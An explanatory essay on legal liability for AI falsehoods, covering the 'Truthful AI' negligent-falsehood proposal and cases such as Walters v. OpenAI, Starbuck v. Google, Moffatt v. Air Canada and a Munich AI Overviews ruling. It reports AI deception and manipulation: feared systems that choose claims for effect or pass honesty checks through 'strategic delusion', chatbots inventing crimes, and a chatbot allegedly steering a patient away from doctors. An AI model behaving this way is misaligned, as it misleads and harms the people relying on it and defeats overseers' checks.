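# Legal liability and regulation for false statements made by AI systems

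## What did "Truthful AI" propose for AI falsehoods?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a request by predicting likely words. Sometimes it produces a false statement that reads like fact, which is usually called a hallucination. Many hallucinations do no harm, but others link an invented crime to a real person, misstate a company's refund rules, or give a lawyer a court case that never took place. When someone loses money or reputation as a result, a court or regulator has to decide whether anyone is responsible, who that is, and what test to apply. The two obvious candidates are the developer, the organisation that built the system, and the deployer, the person or organisation that put it to use.

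Much existing law is hard to apply to AI falsehoods because it depends on the speaker's state of mind, and a language model may have no beliefs or intentions for a court to examine. Under the perjury chapter of the U.S. Code (2024), a witness commits perjury by stating under oath something the witness "does not believe to be true". Fraud by false representation under the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* requires dishonesty, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that damages a person's or company's reputation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

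US advertising law is different. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the Federal Trade Commission (1983) told Congress that it looks at whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The agency does not have to show that the claim deceived anyone, and it did not list intent as an element.

Fault means intention or negligence, as Wagner (2012) uses the word in *Strict Liability*. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. To win a negligence case in the US, a claimant must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it, and so caused an injury of a kind the courts recognise, and courts are more reluctant to allow a claim when the only loss is financial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Strict liability is legal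 responsibility for harm without the need to prove fault. For example, someone hurt by a defective product can recover from the company that sold it however careful the company was, but still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

### The case for a separate standard

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues addressed this mismatch in *Truthful AI* (2021), a year before ChatGPT appeared. Seven of the eight worked at the University of Oxford and one at OpenAI. They were less worried about the random errors of existing models than about future systems that might choose statements for their effect, such as closing a sale, without regard to whether the statements are true.

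"Truthful AI" argued that the pressures that limit human lying would weaken with AI. Laws designed for people who choose their own words would apply to the people behind an AI system only indirectly, for deliberately causing a lie or carelessly failing to prevent one. Social disgrace has little effect on software, and a company can plausibly deny that it wanted the falsehood. Automation would also remove the risk that employees expose a firm's large-scale deception, because the firm would no longer need their cooperation.

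Legal scholars have since disagreed about the remedy. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) share much of the diagnosis that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI might escape it. But they would rely on tools that courts already have, holding the people and companies behind a system to objective standards such as reasonable care. They see a defamatory hallucination as more like a defectively designed product than a careless journalist. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when courts should treat AI conduct as intentional. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks general law is mostly ready, and warns that statutes aimed at one technology entrench the largest firms and go out of date.

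This disagreement matters most where the speaker's mental state is central, as in perjury and fraud. Where courts and agencies already apply objective tests, a special standard for AI needs further justification. Evans and colleagues had such a justification, because they expected high standards to be less burdensome for AI than for people, at least eventually.

Part of that argument is that AI might surpass people at avoiding false statements, as it has surpassed human experts in many other fields. People find it very hard to avoid every statement that experts would think probably false, and even scientists and lawyers with long training in giving evidence make mistakes. A developer might even build a system that its own deployer could not induce to lie. Checking would also be easier, because an evaluator can test an AI system before release and record everything it generates afterwards,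 whereas recording everything a person says would amount to constant surveillance. Deciding whether a statement is true is often simpler than proving that it caused harm.

The last part concerns liberty. A rule against falsehood can deter people from saying things that are true or worth hearing, but Evans and colleagues thought society had less reason to protect a machine's freedom to lie. Ayres and Balkin make a similar point about US free-speech law, where tests such as actual malice exist to protect human speakers from that chilling effect. They also conclude that listeners' rights to receive information would not justify a test based on intent for AI programs.

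Most of the proposal was a forecast. "Truthful AI" acknowledged that in 2021 nobody knew how to build a system that consistently met a high standard of truthfulness, and that compliance costs could price some uses of AI out of the market. It therefore proposed basing the standard on what current systems can manage, except where a falsehood would do so much damage that AI should be priced out until it improves.

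### Why truth, and not belief or damage

A rule against *damaging* falsehoods would require someone to trace the statement's effects, which is slow and expensive. It would also miss people who never discovered that an AI system had misled them.

A rule of *honesty* would require an AI system's statements to match its beliefs. Evans and colleagues doubted that evaluators could enforce this, because nobody had a reliable way to establish what an arbitrary system believes, and a developer who wanted room to deceive could build one that was especially hard to interpret. Large systems with many parts pose a further problem. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false, and a network of AI components could likewise produce a falsehood without any component contradicting its own beliefs. The most serious loophole seems to be what Evans and colleagues call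 strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and stating a useful falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood and so pass the honesty check.

Interpretability research has weakened the first of these objections a little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes cases in which researchers can determine what a model assesses as true. Where they cannot, honesty has no working definition. Evans and colleagues accepted honesty tests as a supplement. Some developers use "truthful" differently. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), defines it as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes, which *Truthful AI* calls honesty.

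"Truthful AI" proposes judging an AI system's statements by whether they are true. This standard would still allow a system to stay silent or to mislead with carefully chosen truths. To address the second problem, "Truthful AI" suggests that users ask the system whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading. The system's answer would also have to be true.

### The test for a negligent falsehood

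Every AI system makes some errors, and evaluators do not always know the truth. "Truthful AI" therefore proposed a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

The acceptable risk that a statement is false depends on the setting and on how confidently the system makes the claim. A statement that is more likely true than not can still be unacceptable if the system presents it as nearly certain. On disputed questions, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, evaluators could penalise flat assertions and allow hedged ones. They could even allow a suggestion that the Earth is flat if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees.

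Whether the system could feasibly have recognized the falsehood depends on the information it had, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. Why the system produced the statement is irrelevant. Harm is also irrelevant, unlike in a negligence case in court, where a claimant has to prove an injury.

Evans and colleagues sketched two ways to establish negligence. The simpler one compares an AI system's claim with the answers of other systems built for similar purposes. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet (UV) light, when they block only UVB, one part of it. Evaluators put the other systems in the same position and ask them about the hats. If almost all of them give markedly more truthful answers (including "I don't know"), the original claim was negligent.

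The comparison ignores how capable the particular hat-selling system was, since otherwise a company could excuse itself by deploying a weak system. A small developer could therefore do its best and still break the standard because its system was less capable than others. For that developer, the rule would work more like strict liability than ordinary negligence.

Comparing AI systems doesn't work when a niche has only one system or when every seller's AI has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but doing this for many markets would be expensive.

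The alternative uses scores:

1. Evaluators give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, using everything now known, including facts that came to light after the system made the statement.
2. A benchmark group of AI systems, trained to approximate such scores but with limited resources, scores the same statement.
3. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood.

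The figures below are invented. In the first year, the evaluators have a laboratory test of the hats, while the benchmark systems have only the product description and rate the claim as plausible. By the third year, newer benchmark systems can infer from the description that the fabric lets some UV through.

| Statement | Evaluators | Benchmark | Threshold | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
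| "Blocks almost all UV", year 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | No |
| Same statement, year 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| "Protects you well from the sun", year 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Same statement, higher threshold | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |

The hats stay the same throughout, but the UV claim becomes negligent because AI has become good enough to catch it. The standard therefore rises without anyone rewriting the rule. Moving the threshold also raises the standard, as the last two rows show. Statements of probability are the one exception. If the evaluators put the chance of an event at 10 per cent and the benchmark systems put it at 40 per cent, an answer of 25 per cent is not negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark's is.

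The standard rises automatically only if AI gets better at the task, and progress can be uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI in legal research, reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In a field like this, a standard tied to what other systems can do might stay the same for a while, or fall.

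### Who would answer for it

Evans and colleagues attribute a falsehood to one of three causes. The developer may have built a system that does not reliably aim at truth. The deployer, whom they call the principal, may have instructed the system to depart from the truth or otherwise caused it to do so. An outside source may have given it misleading information.

Responsibility for a negligent falsehood falls on the developer or the deployer, depending on whose failure mostly caused it, the details of the standard, and any agreement between the two. Relying on an outside source normally excuses both, because a statement is not negligent if there was good reason to trust its source. If there was no good reason to trust the source, relying on it counts as a failure by the developer or deployer. If the source was another AI system, that system may itself have produced a negligent falsehood.

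Neither company could use ignorance that it created as a defense. Suppose the hat company had the laboratory report but never gave its sales system access to it. If it reasonably should have, the proposal would plausibly treat the company as though it had deployed a system that "knowingly" made the false claim. Penalties would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

### Who would do the checking

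Certification means checking before release that a system meets a standard of truthfulness. The certifier needs extensive access to the system and many test questions that resemble what real users will ask. If one input in a thousand produces a negligent falsehood, measuring that rate takes thousands of inputs. The certifier also has to decide how to add up errors of different sizes. Evans and colleagues suggest counting each claim's error as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* gives more weight to gross falsehoods. Ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 count for as much in total as one with an accuracy of 0 if *a* = 1, but only a hundredth as much if *a* = 3.

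The weak point of certification is that the company might certify one system and deploy another. No general technical fix existed in 2021, so the fallback was occasional audits with severe consequences for cheating.

Adjudication means judging after release whether a challenged statement, or the system that made it, broke the standard. Adjudicators work with real conversations, which certifiers can only imitate, but they need records of what the system generated and in what context, the capacity to handle many complaints, and some power to punish. A certifier that does not understand a new design may block it, an adjudicator may stifle unorthodox ideas, and political interests could capture either. Another kind of body, modelled on consumer-protection groups, would test systems already in use by trying to elicit falsehoods, and would publish the results. It could expose a company that had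 swapped systems after certification, and bring cases to the adjudicators.

Standards could be optional, with developers seeking a certificate because customers want one and losing it if the system later misbehaves. Or they could be mandatory within some domain, such as an app store, AI sales in the travel industry, or a whole country with licensed exceptions for researchers. Industry could write and enforce the rules itself, or legislators could do so. When a few companies control all the capable systems, the law and public pressure can reach those companies. Once many groups have such systems, and some of those groups are beyond the reach of local courts, platforms that admit only systems meeting the standard look more practical.

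Evans and colleagues outlined these options without choosing among them, and asked for small experiments in narrow domains first. They expected some organisations to resist a truthfulness standard because they would risk breaking it, and others because they would prefer to go on saying false things. A car maker can easily verify what its AI tells customers about fuel consumption, but a public health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have faced a much greater risk of breaking the standard.

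"Truthful AI" predicted that if nobody built any of the institutions it proposed, existing law and social disapproval would apply by default and fall mainly on deployers. Courts have since had to decide cases about AI falsehoods under existing law.

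## When is an AI company liable for defaming someone?

Defamation suits have produced some of the most detailed rulings on AI falsehoods. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose posts appear in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, had counted nine such claims in US courts by July 2026. A US claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. The defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant that would damage their reputation.
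2. The defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication.
3. The defendant was at fault. Private people must usually show at least negligence, and public figures must show actual malice.
4. The statement caused harm, unless state law presumes it.

Delaware presumes harm for some kinds of statement, but Tennessee does not (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). In every state, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence to prove actual malice, which is more than civil claims usually require. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Courts can therefore avoid asking what a chatbot knows, but the requirement makes actual malice hard to prove because no employee normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

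### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent case. It named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, "who is accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, according to Walters's complaint as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Walters had no part in the real lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl never published the claim.

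Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough for OpenAI to win.

The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. Riehl had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms warning of incorrect output, and had seen several disclaimers. ChatGPT had also replied that it could not provide what he wanted. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) excerpts a later ruling that lists these circumstances. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

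The second ground was fault. Cason found that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice, but she held that he had not shown even negligence. He had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified about the company's work to reduce errors.

Walters argued instead that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would sometimes invent false statements about people. Every language model of the time did this, however careful its developer, so his theory would make a developer liable for every defamatory hallucination simply because it had released the model. Cason concluded that this amounted to strict liability. The US Supreme Court does not allow states to impose defamation liability without fault, at least on matters of public concern.

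He argued similarly for actual malice, saying that OpenAI knew ChatGPT hallucinated but marketed it as a research tool anyway. Cason answered that nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads her as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination can never have actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, because a company could take those steps and still ignore a complaint about a specific falsehood.

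The last ground was damages. Walters conceded that the output had caused him no loss, and he could not rely on presumed harm without actual malice. He also could not seek punitive damages, because Georgia law requires a claimant to request a correction or retraction first and he had not asked OpenAI for one.

Cason's test of negligence and the negligent-falsehood standard in "Truthful AI" both use the rest of the industry as the baseline. But Cason compared OpenAI's precautions with those of a reasonable company, whereas "Truthful AI" would compare ChatGPT's statement with what other systems would have said. If almost all the other chatbots of 2023 had admitted that they could not summarise Riehl's document, the claim about Walters would have been a negligent falsehood, regardless of OpenAI's precautions, Riehl's disbelief or the absence of harm. If the other chatbots would also have invented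 a lawsuit, OpenAI would probably have passed both tests.

Goldman objects that any appeal to industry standards raises expensive questions of fact, such as which industry is relevant and whether a company should have adopted a new technique that few others use. The proposal in "Truthful AI" would not avoid all of these questions, because someone would still have to choose the systems for comparison.

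### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in October 2025, as Reason's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) reports. He had already settled a suit against Meta over different AI output. His Delaware complaint against Google lists 22 outputs from its AI products, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, been convicted of assault, and shot a man in the leg. The outputs attributed some of the accusations to an ex-wife who does not exist.

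Unlike Walters, Starbuck says that he warned the company first. In December 2023 he posted on X about earlier false claims and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck then sent Google two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both. All 22 outputs came after those letters.

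Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had failed to allege publication, actual malice or harm. It did not contend that the outputs were true. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Delaware sets a particularly low bar, requiring only that success be possible. Judge Meghan Adams rejected the motion on 24 July 2026 without testing any of Starbuck's evidence.

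To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on two people who had asked him about claims they had seen, and partly on a figure supposedly produced by Google's AI, that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was relying on the same AI that his complaint described as often wrong. Adams replied that she could not assume, in Google's favour, that the AI was always wrong.

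The letters were Starbuck's most useful evidence of actual malice. Adams had not seen them, because neither side had supplied them. She reasoned that they might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output without leading to a correction, which would be enough at this stage. Google argued that notice to its lawyers was not notice to its engineers, but Adams did not rule out that the legal department was among the groups responsible for the output. She also noted the allegation that Google's AI had fabricated sources, since courts can treat fabrication as evidence of malice.

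Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google said that manipulative prompts could explain the admission. Adams thought it possible that the AI had reviewed its own design, learned that Google had built it to defame Starbuck, and reported this accurately. If so, Google would have acted deliberately. She called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

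The admission looks like weak evidence. A language model does not ordinarily have access to its developer's motives, and it can invent a plausible confession in reply to a leading question as easily as it can invent a plausible crime. Google's internal records would be much better evidence of what its employees intended. The figure of 2.8 million users is unreliable for the same reason, unless the system had access to usage logs.

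On harm, Adams accepted Starbuck's account of his emotional distress, including his fear of an attack on his family. She did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. The Munich Regional Court had to decide whether such a summary was Google's own statement or only displayed other people's statements (LG München I, 2026).

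The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, Google produced two AI Overviews in response to searches for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One began by affirming that the business was known for dubious practices. Between them, the summaries stated that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and often changed names to make themselves harder to identify. One also said that the parent company billed people based on telephone calls that never took place.

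Google's AI had apparently mixed the publishers up with unrelated companies. One linked source, a law firm's warning about another business, did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

The court held on 28 May that the summaries were Google's own statements. They answered the question with original wording and headings, and ended with advice for customers. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the results to Google because it had chosen to offer the AI and controlled its algorithms.

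Google tried to rely on the protection that German courts give search engines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it cannot investigate every page it links to and people could hardly use the internet without one. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages beneath it without contacting their authors, and people can search without AI Overviews.

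An earlier ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either, because an AI Overview supplies an answer rather than suggesting a question. The protection for hosts under the EU's Digital Services Act did not apply because Google was doing more than storing information for someone else. The court also found that Google's position would leave a gap, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, and Google would have had to remove only obvious violations.

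Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check. But German law already holds publishers responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges applied the same reasoning to a summary that makes sense by itself and gives no sign that it may be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to read all the sources.

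Freedom of expression did not protect the statements that the court classed as opinions either. They rested on false facts, and because an algorithm had generated them, they did not express a conviction that anyone at Google had reached. The publishers lost on a statement about their working with a debt-collection firm, because they had not shown that it was false and the court considered it too harmless to make Google prove it true.

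The court issued an interim injunction, an order to stop repeating the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers only had to make their case credible, partly through a sworn statement, and a court could view the facts differently after a full trial. German law does not require fault for such an order. The court awarded no damages, which would ordinarily have required the publishers to prove intention or negligence.

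Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor reported on it for Deutsche Welle. In October, Forrester (2026) wrote in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts now treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### How much do warnings help?

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the Munich court gave little weight to users' general awareness that AI makes mistakes. Much of the difference is that the courts considered different readers. Judge Cason considered one journalist who had experience of ChatGPT's errors, had seen warnings and doubted the answer. The Munich judges considered anyone who might search for a publisher, and they found no warning in the summary itself. It is less clear how they would have treated a prominent warning, given their doubts about a feature that people must always check.

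A US court made a similar distinction in *Keene v. Google*. James Keene, a former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one instance for murdering three women. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed most of the case to continue. Google relied on a disclaimer that its summaries "may include mistakes", but the parties disagreed about whether users had seen it, so Durkin did not consider it.

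He also rejected the comparison with *Walters*, because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants factual information and has not asked an AI to produce a piece of work. In his view, the link to Wikipedia weakened Google's position by suggesting that the summary reported what the article said, which, Reason recounts, it did not. Volokh has argued more generally that a statement can be defamatory even when readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. That seems right for serious accusations, since an employer who thinks a claim of murder is probably a mistake may still hire someone else.

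### What happens after a complaint

Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received an apology each time. His amended complaint of 14 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that false summaries continued until late September 2026, including one that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He must prove actual malice, and he argues that Google knew about the problem for well over a year without taking reasonable steps to correct it.

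Notice of this kind makes a stronger case than Walters had. But a language model generates each answer afresh, so a company may suppress one false sentence and later find that the model produces a different one about the same person. It is therefore hard to say whether Google, if it knew that its AI had falsely called Keene a murderer, recklessly disregarded the truth when the AI later called him a kingpin. Neither *Keene* nor *Starbuck* has reached the stage at which a court would have to decide this. In Munich the same unpredictability counted against Google, because the summary had changed but nobody could be sure that the old claims would not return.

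Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have an easier case to make than Walters did. It alleges that Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. If the court treats it as a private claimant, it may need to prove only negligence, and unlike Walters, it can point to lost business. The case has moved slowly, and a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, as Reason (2026) reports.

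In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender. Defamation claimants in Canada do not have to prove that the defendant was careless, though the defendant can raise defences such as truth.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a Facebook post must therefore normally sue the person who wrote it, not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the company helped to create. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, concludes that it therefore does not cover AI-generated content. For much the same reason, the Munich court rejected Google's claim that it was merely a host.

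OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss *Walters*, and neither did Google in its three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck*. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl had not understood the statement as defamatory, that ChatGPT's output was not a publication, and that Walters could not show actual malice.

A company would have a better defence if its AI accurately quoted a defamatory sentence from someone else's website, because another person would have provided the information. That defence is weak in Keene's case because the Wikipedia article that Google's summaries cited did not contain the false claims.

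## Who pays when a user relies on a false answer?

Someone who loses money by relying on a false answer from an AI system can often sue for negligent misrepresentation. This claim applies when a speaker carelessly gives false information to someone they owe a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The best-known negligent misrepresentation ruling about a chatbot concerned an airline refund of less than C$900.

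### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked its support chatbot about them. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

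Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back, applied for the refund on 17 November, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed to the link and did not pay the refund.

Moffatt then brought a claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. This is an online body that resolves some claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), he found that Moffatt had proved all five elements:

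| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because Moffatt was a customer buying its service |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own policy page contradicted it |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
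| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase the airline had not used, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

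Moffatt would have paid C$979.48 with bereavement fares. Rivers awarded him C$650.88, the difference between that and what he had paid, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Rivers had very little evidence about how careful Air Canada had been. The airline did not reveal what kind of chatbot it was using or how anyone had tested it. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to check one page against another. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI won partly because the claimant could not show what a reasonable company would have done differently. If other courts followed Rivers, a business would be liable for most wrong answers about its own policies unless it produced evidence of its precautions. That seems fair for refund rules, because the airline writes them and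 can easily check a chatbot's answers against them.

A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and this one did not decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline referred to such terms but never supplied them. Another company might produce its terms, or rely on warnings as OpenAI did in *Walters*. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the false answer may have come from a script that a person wrote.

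Rivers held the deployer liable, and his decision does not mention a developer. "Truthful AI" would base liability on whose failure mostly caused the falsehood. Moffatt did not have to establish that, which helps customers because they rarely know who built a company's chatbot. If an outside supplier was at fault, the airline could try to recover the money under their contract.

### The invented campus in Hangzhou

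People who use a general-purpose chatbot directly usually deal with a company that is both developer and deployer. In 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked one such chatbot in China about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. It kept repeating the claim when he objected. After he presented proof, it generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*.

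Liang did sue there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. Two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), though the court had published its own account of the case but not the judgment.

The court held that the chatbot's promise to pay was not binding on anyone. Chinese law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can make commitments, and the company had not used the chatbot to convey any intention to pay. Liang also could not reasonably treat the output of a probabilistic system as a promise by the company.

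Liang had to prove fault for the false information. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, because its output has no stable quality that an inspector could check. This ruled out strict product liability, which the court also thought would burden developers and hinder innovation.

The company had met its duty of care by clearly warning users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface that AI content might be wrong, and by taking the technical measures standard in the industry. Chinese rules require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but the court did not read them as a guarantee of true answers, since no company could review every answer a general chatbot gives. Liang had also shown no loss, because the invented campus had not affected any of his decisions.

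Differences in the facts partly explain why the result differs from *Moffatt*. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about a policy that the airline itself had written, whereas Liang's chatbot had to answer questions on every subject. Moffatt also paid for flights because of the answer. But the decisions still disagree about trust, since Rivers thought a customer could trust a chatbot as much as any other page on the site, while the Hangzhou court thought the nature of the technology made it unreasonable to trust the promise. A case against a Chinese airline whose chatbot misquoted its refund policy would test how far the Hangzhou reasoning extends.

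The court added that providers must meet higher technical standards if their services extend to fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. It did not have to decide whether a general chatbot's service extends to healthcare whenever someone asks it a medical question.

### A medical claim against OpenAI

A US court may have to consider a question close to this one. Scott Winters, a pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations.

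Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT about his health and uploaded medical records. He says GPT-4o, the OpenAI model he was using, diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder and drafted a recovery plan. When he described dizzy spells, it recommended resting in a recliner and suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. On 13 July 2025 he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the model replied that it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors said immobility was the likely cause.

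None of his eight claims is for negligent misrepresentation. The main ones concern ChatGPT's design and OpenAI's warnings, and in them he tries several ways to avoid the problem that defeated Walters.

To succeed on strict liability, Winters would have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. The Hangzhou court rejected that classification under Chinese law, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product.

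Winters argues in his negligence claims that OpenAI should have taken precautions such as automatically ending conversations during medical emergencies. He says it already had a similar safeguard for requests that infringe copyright. He would still have to prove that the safeguard was practical for medical conversations, where recognising an emergency may be much harder than recognising a request for song lyrics.

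He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. California law presumes carelessness when a defendant breaks a law and thereby causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent. If that presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it took care. One of the two laws he cites, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism. His argument based on the older ban on unlicensed medicine looks stronger, though a court would have to accept that a company can practise medicine through software.

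CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. The interface also warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Winters calls that warning "meager" and says ChatGPT advised him to see a doctor less often as their conversations grew longer. Causation may be harder for him to prove. He had seen many doctors who he felt dismissed his symptoms, so OpenAI could argue that he would have stayed at home anyway. He says the chatbot persuaded him to ignore relatives who urged him to get help.

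No ruling in the case had appeared in news reports by early December 2026. Similar suits are accumulating. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT recommended the mixture of Xanax and kratom he overdosed on, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on ChatGPT's schedule for reducing her medication.

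### What have consumer-protection agencies done?

An agency can act without waiting for a user to be injured. It can pursue a false statement by an AI system, such as a wrong dose, or a company's false statement about its system, such as an advertisement that exaggerates the system's accuracy. Most of the best-known cases involve companies' statements about their systems.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain what any such figures it advertised meant and how it had calculated them, or to hire an independent auditor to support them. It also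 agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses. The company paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

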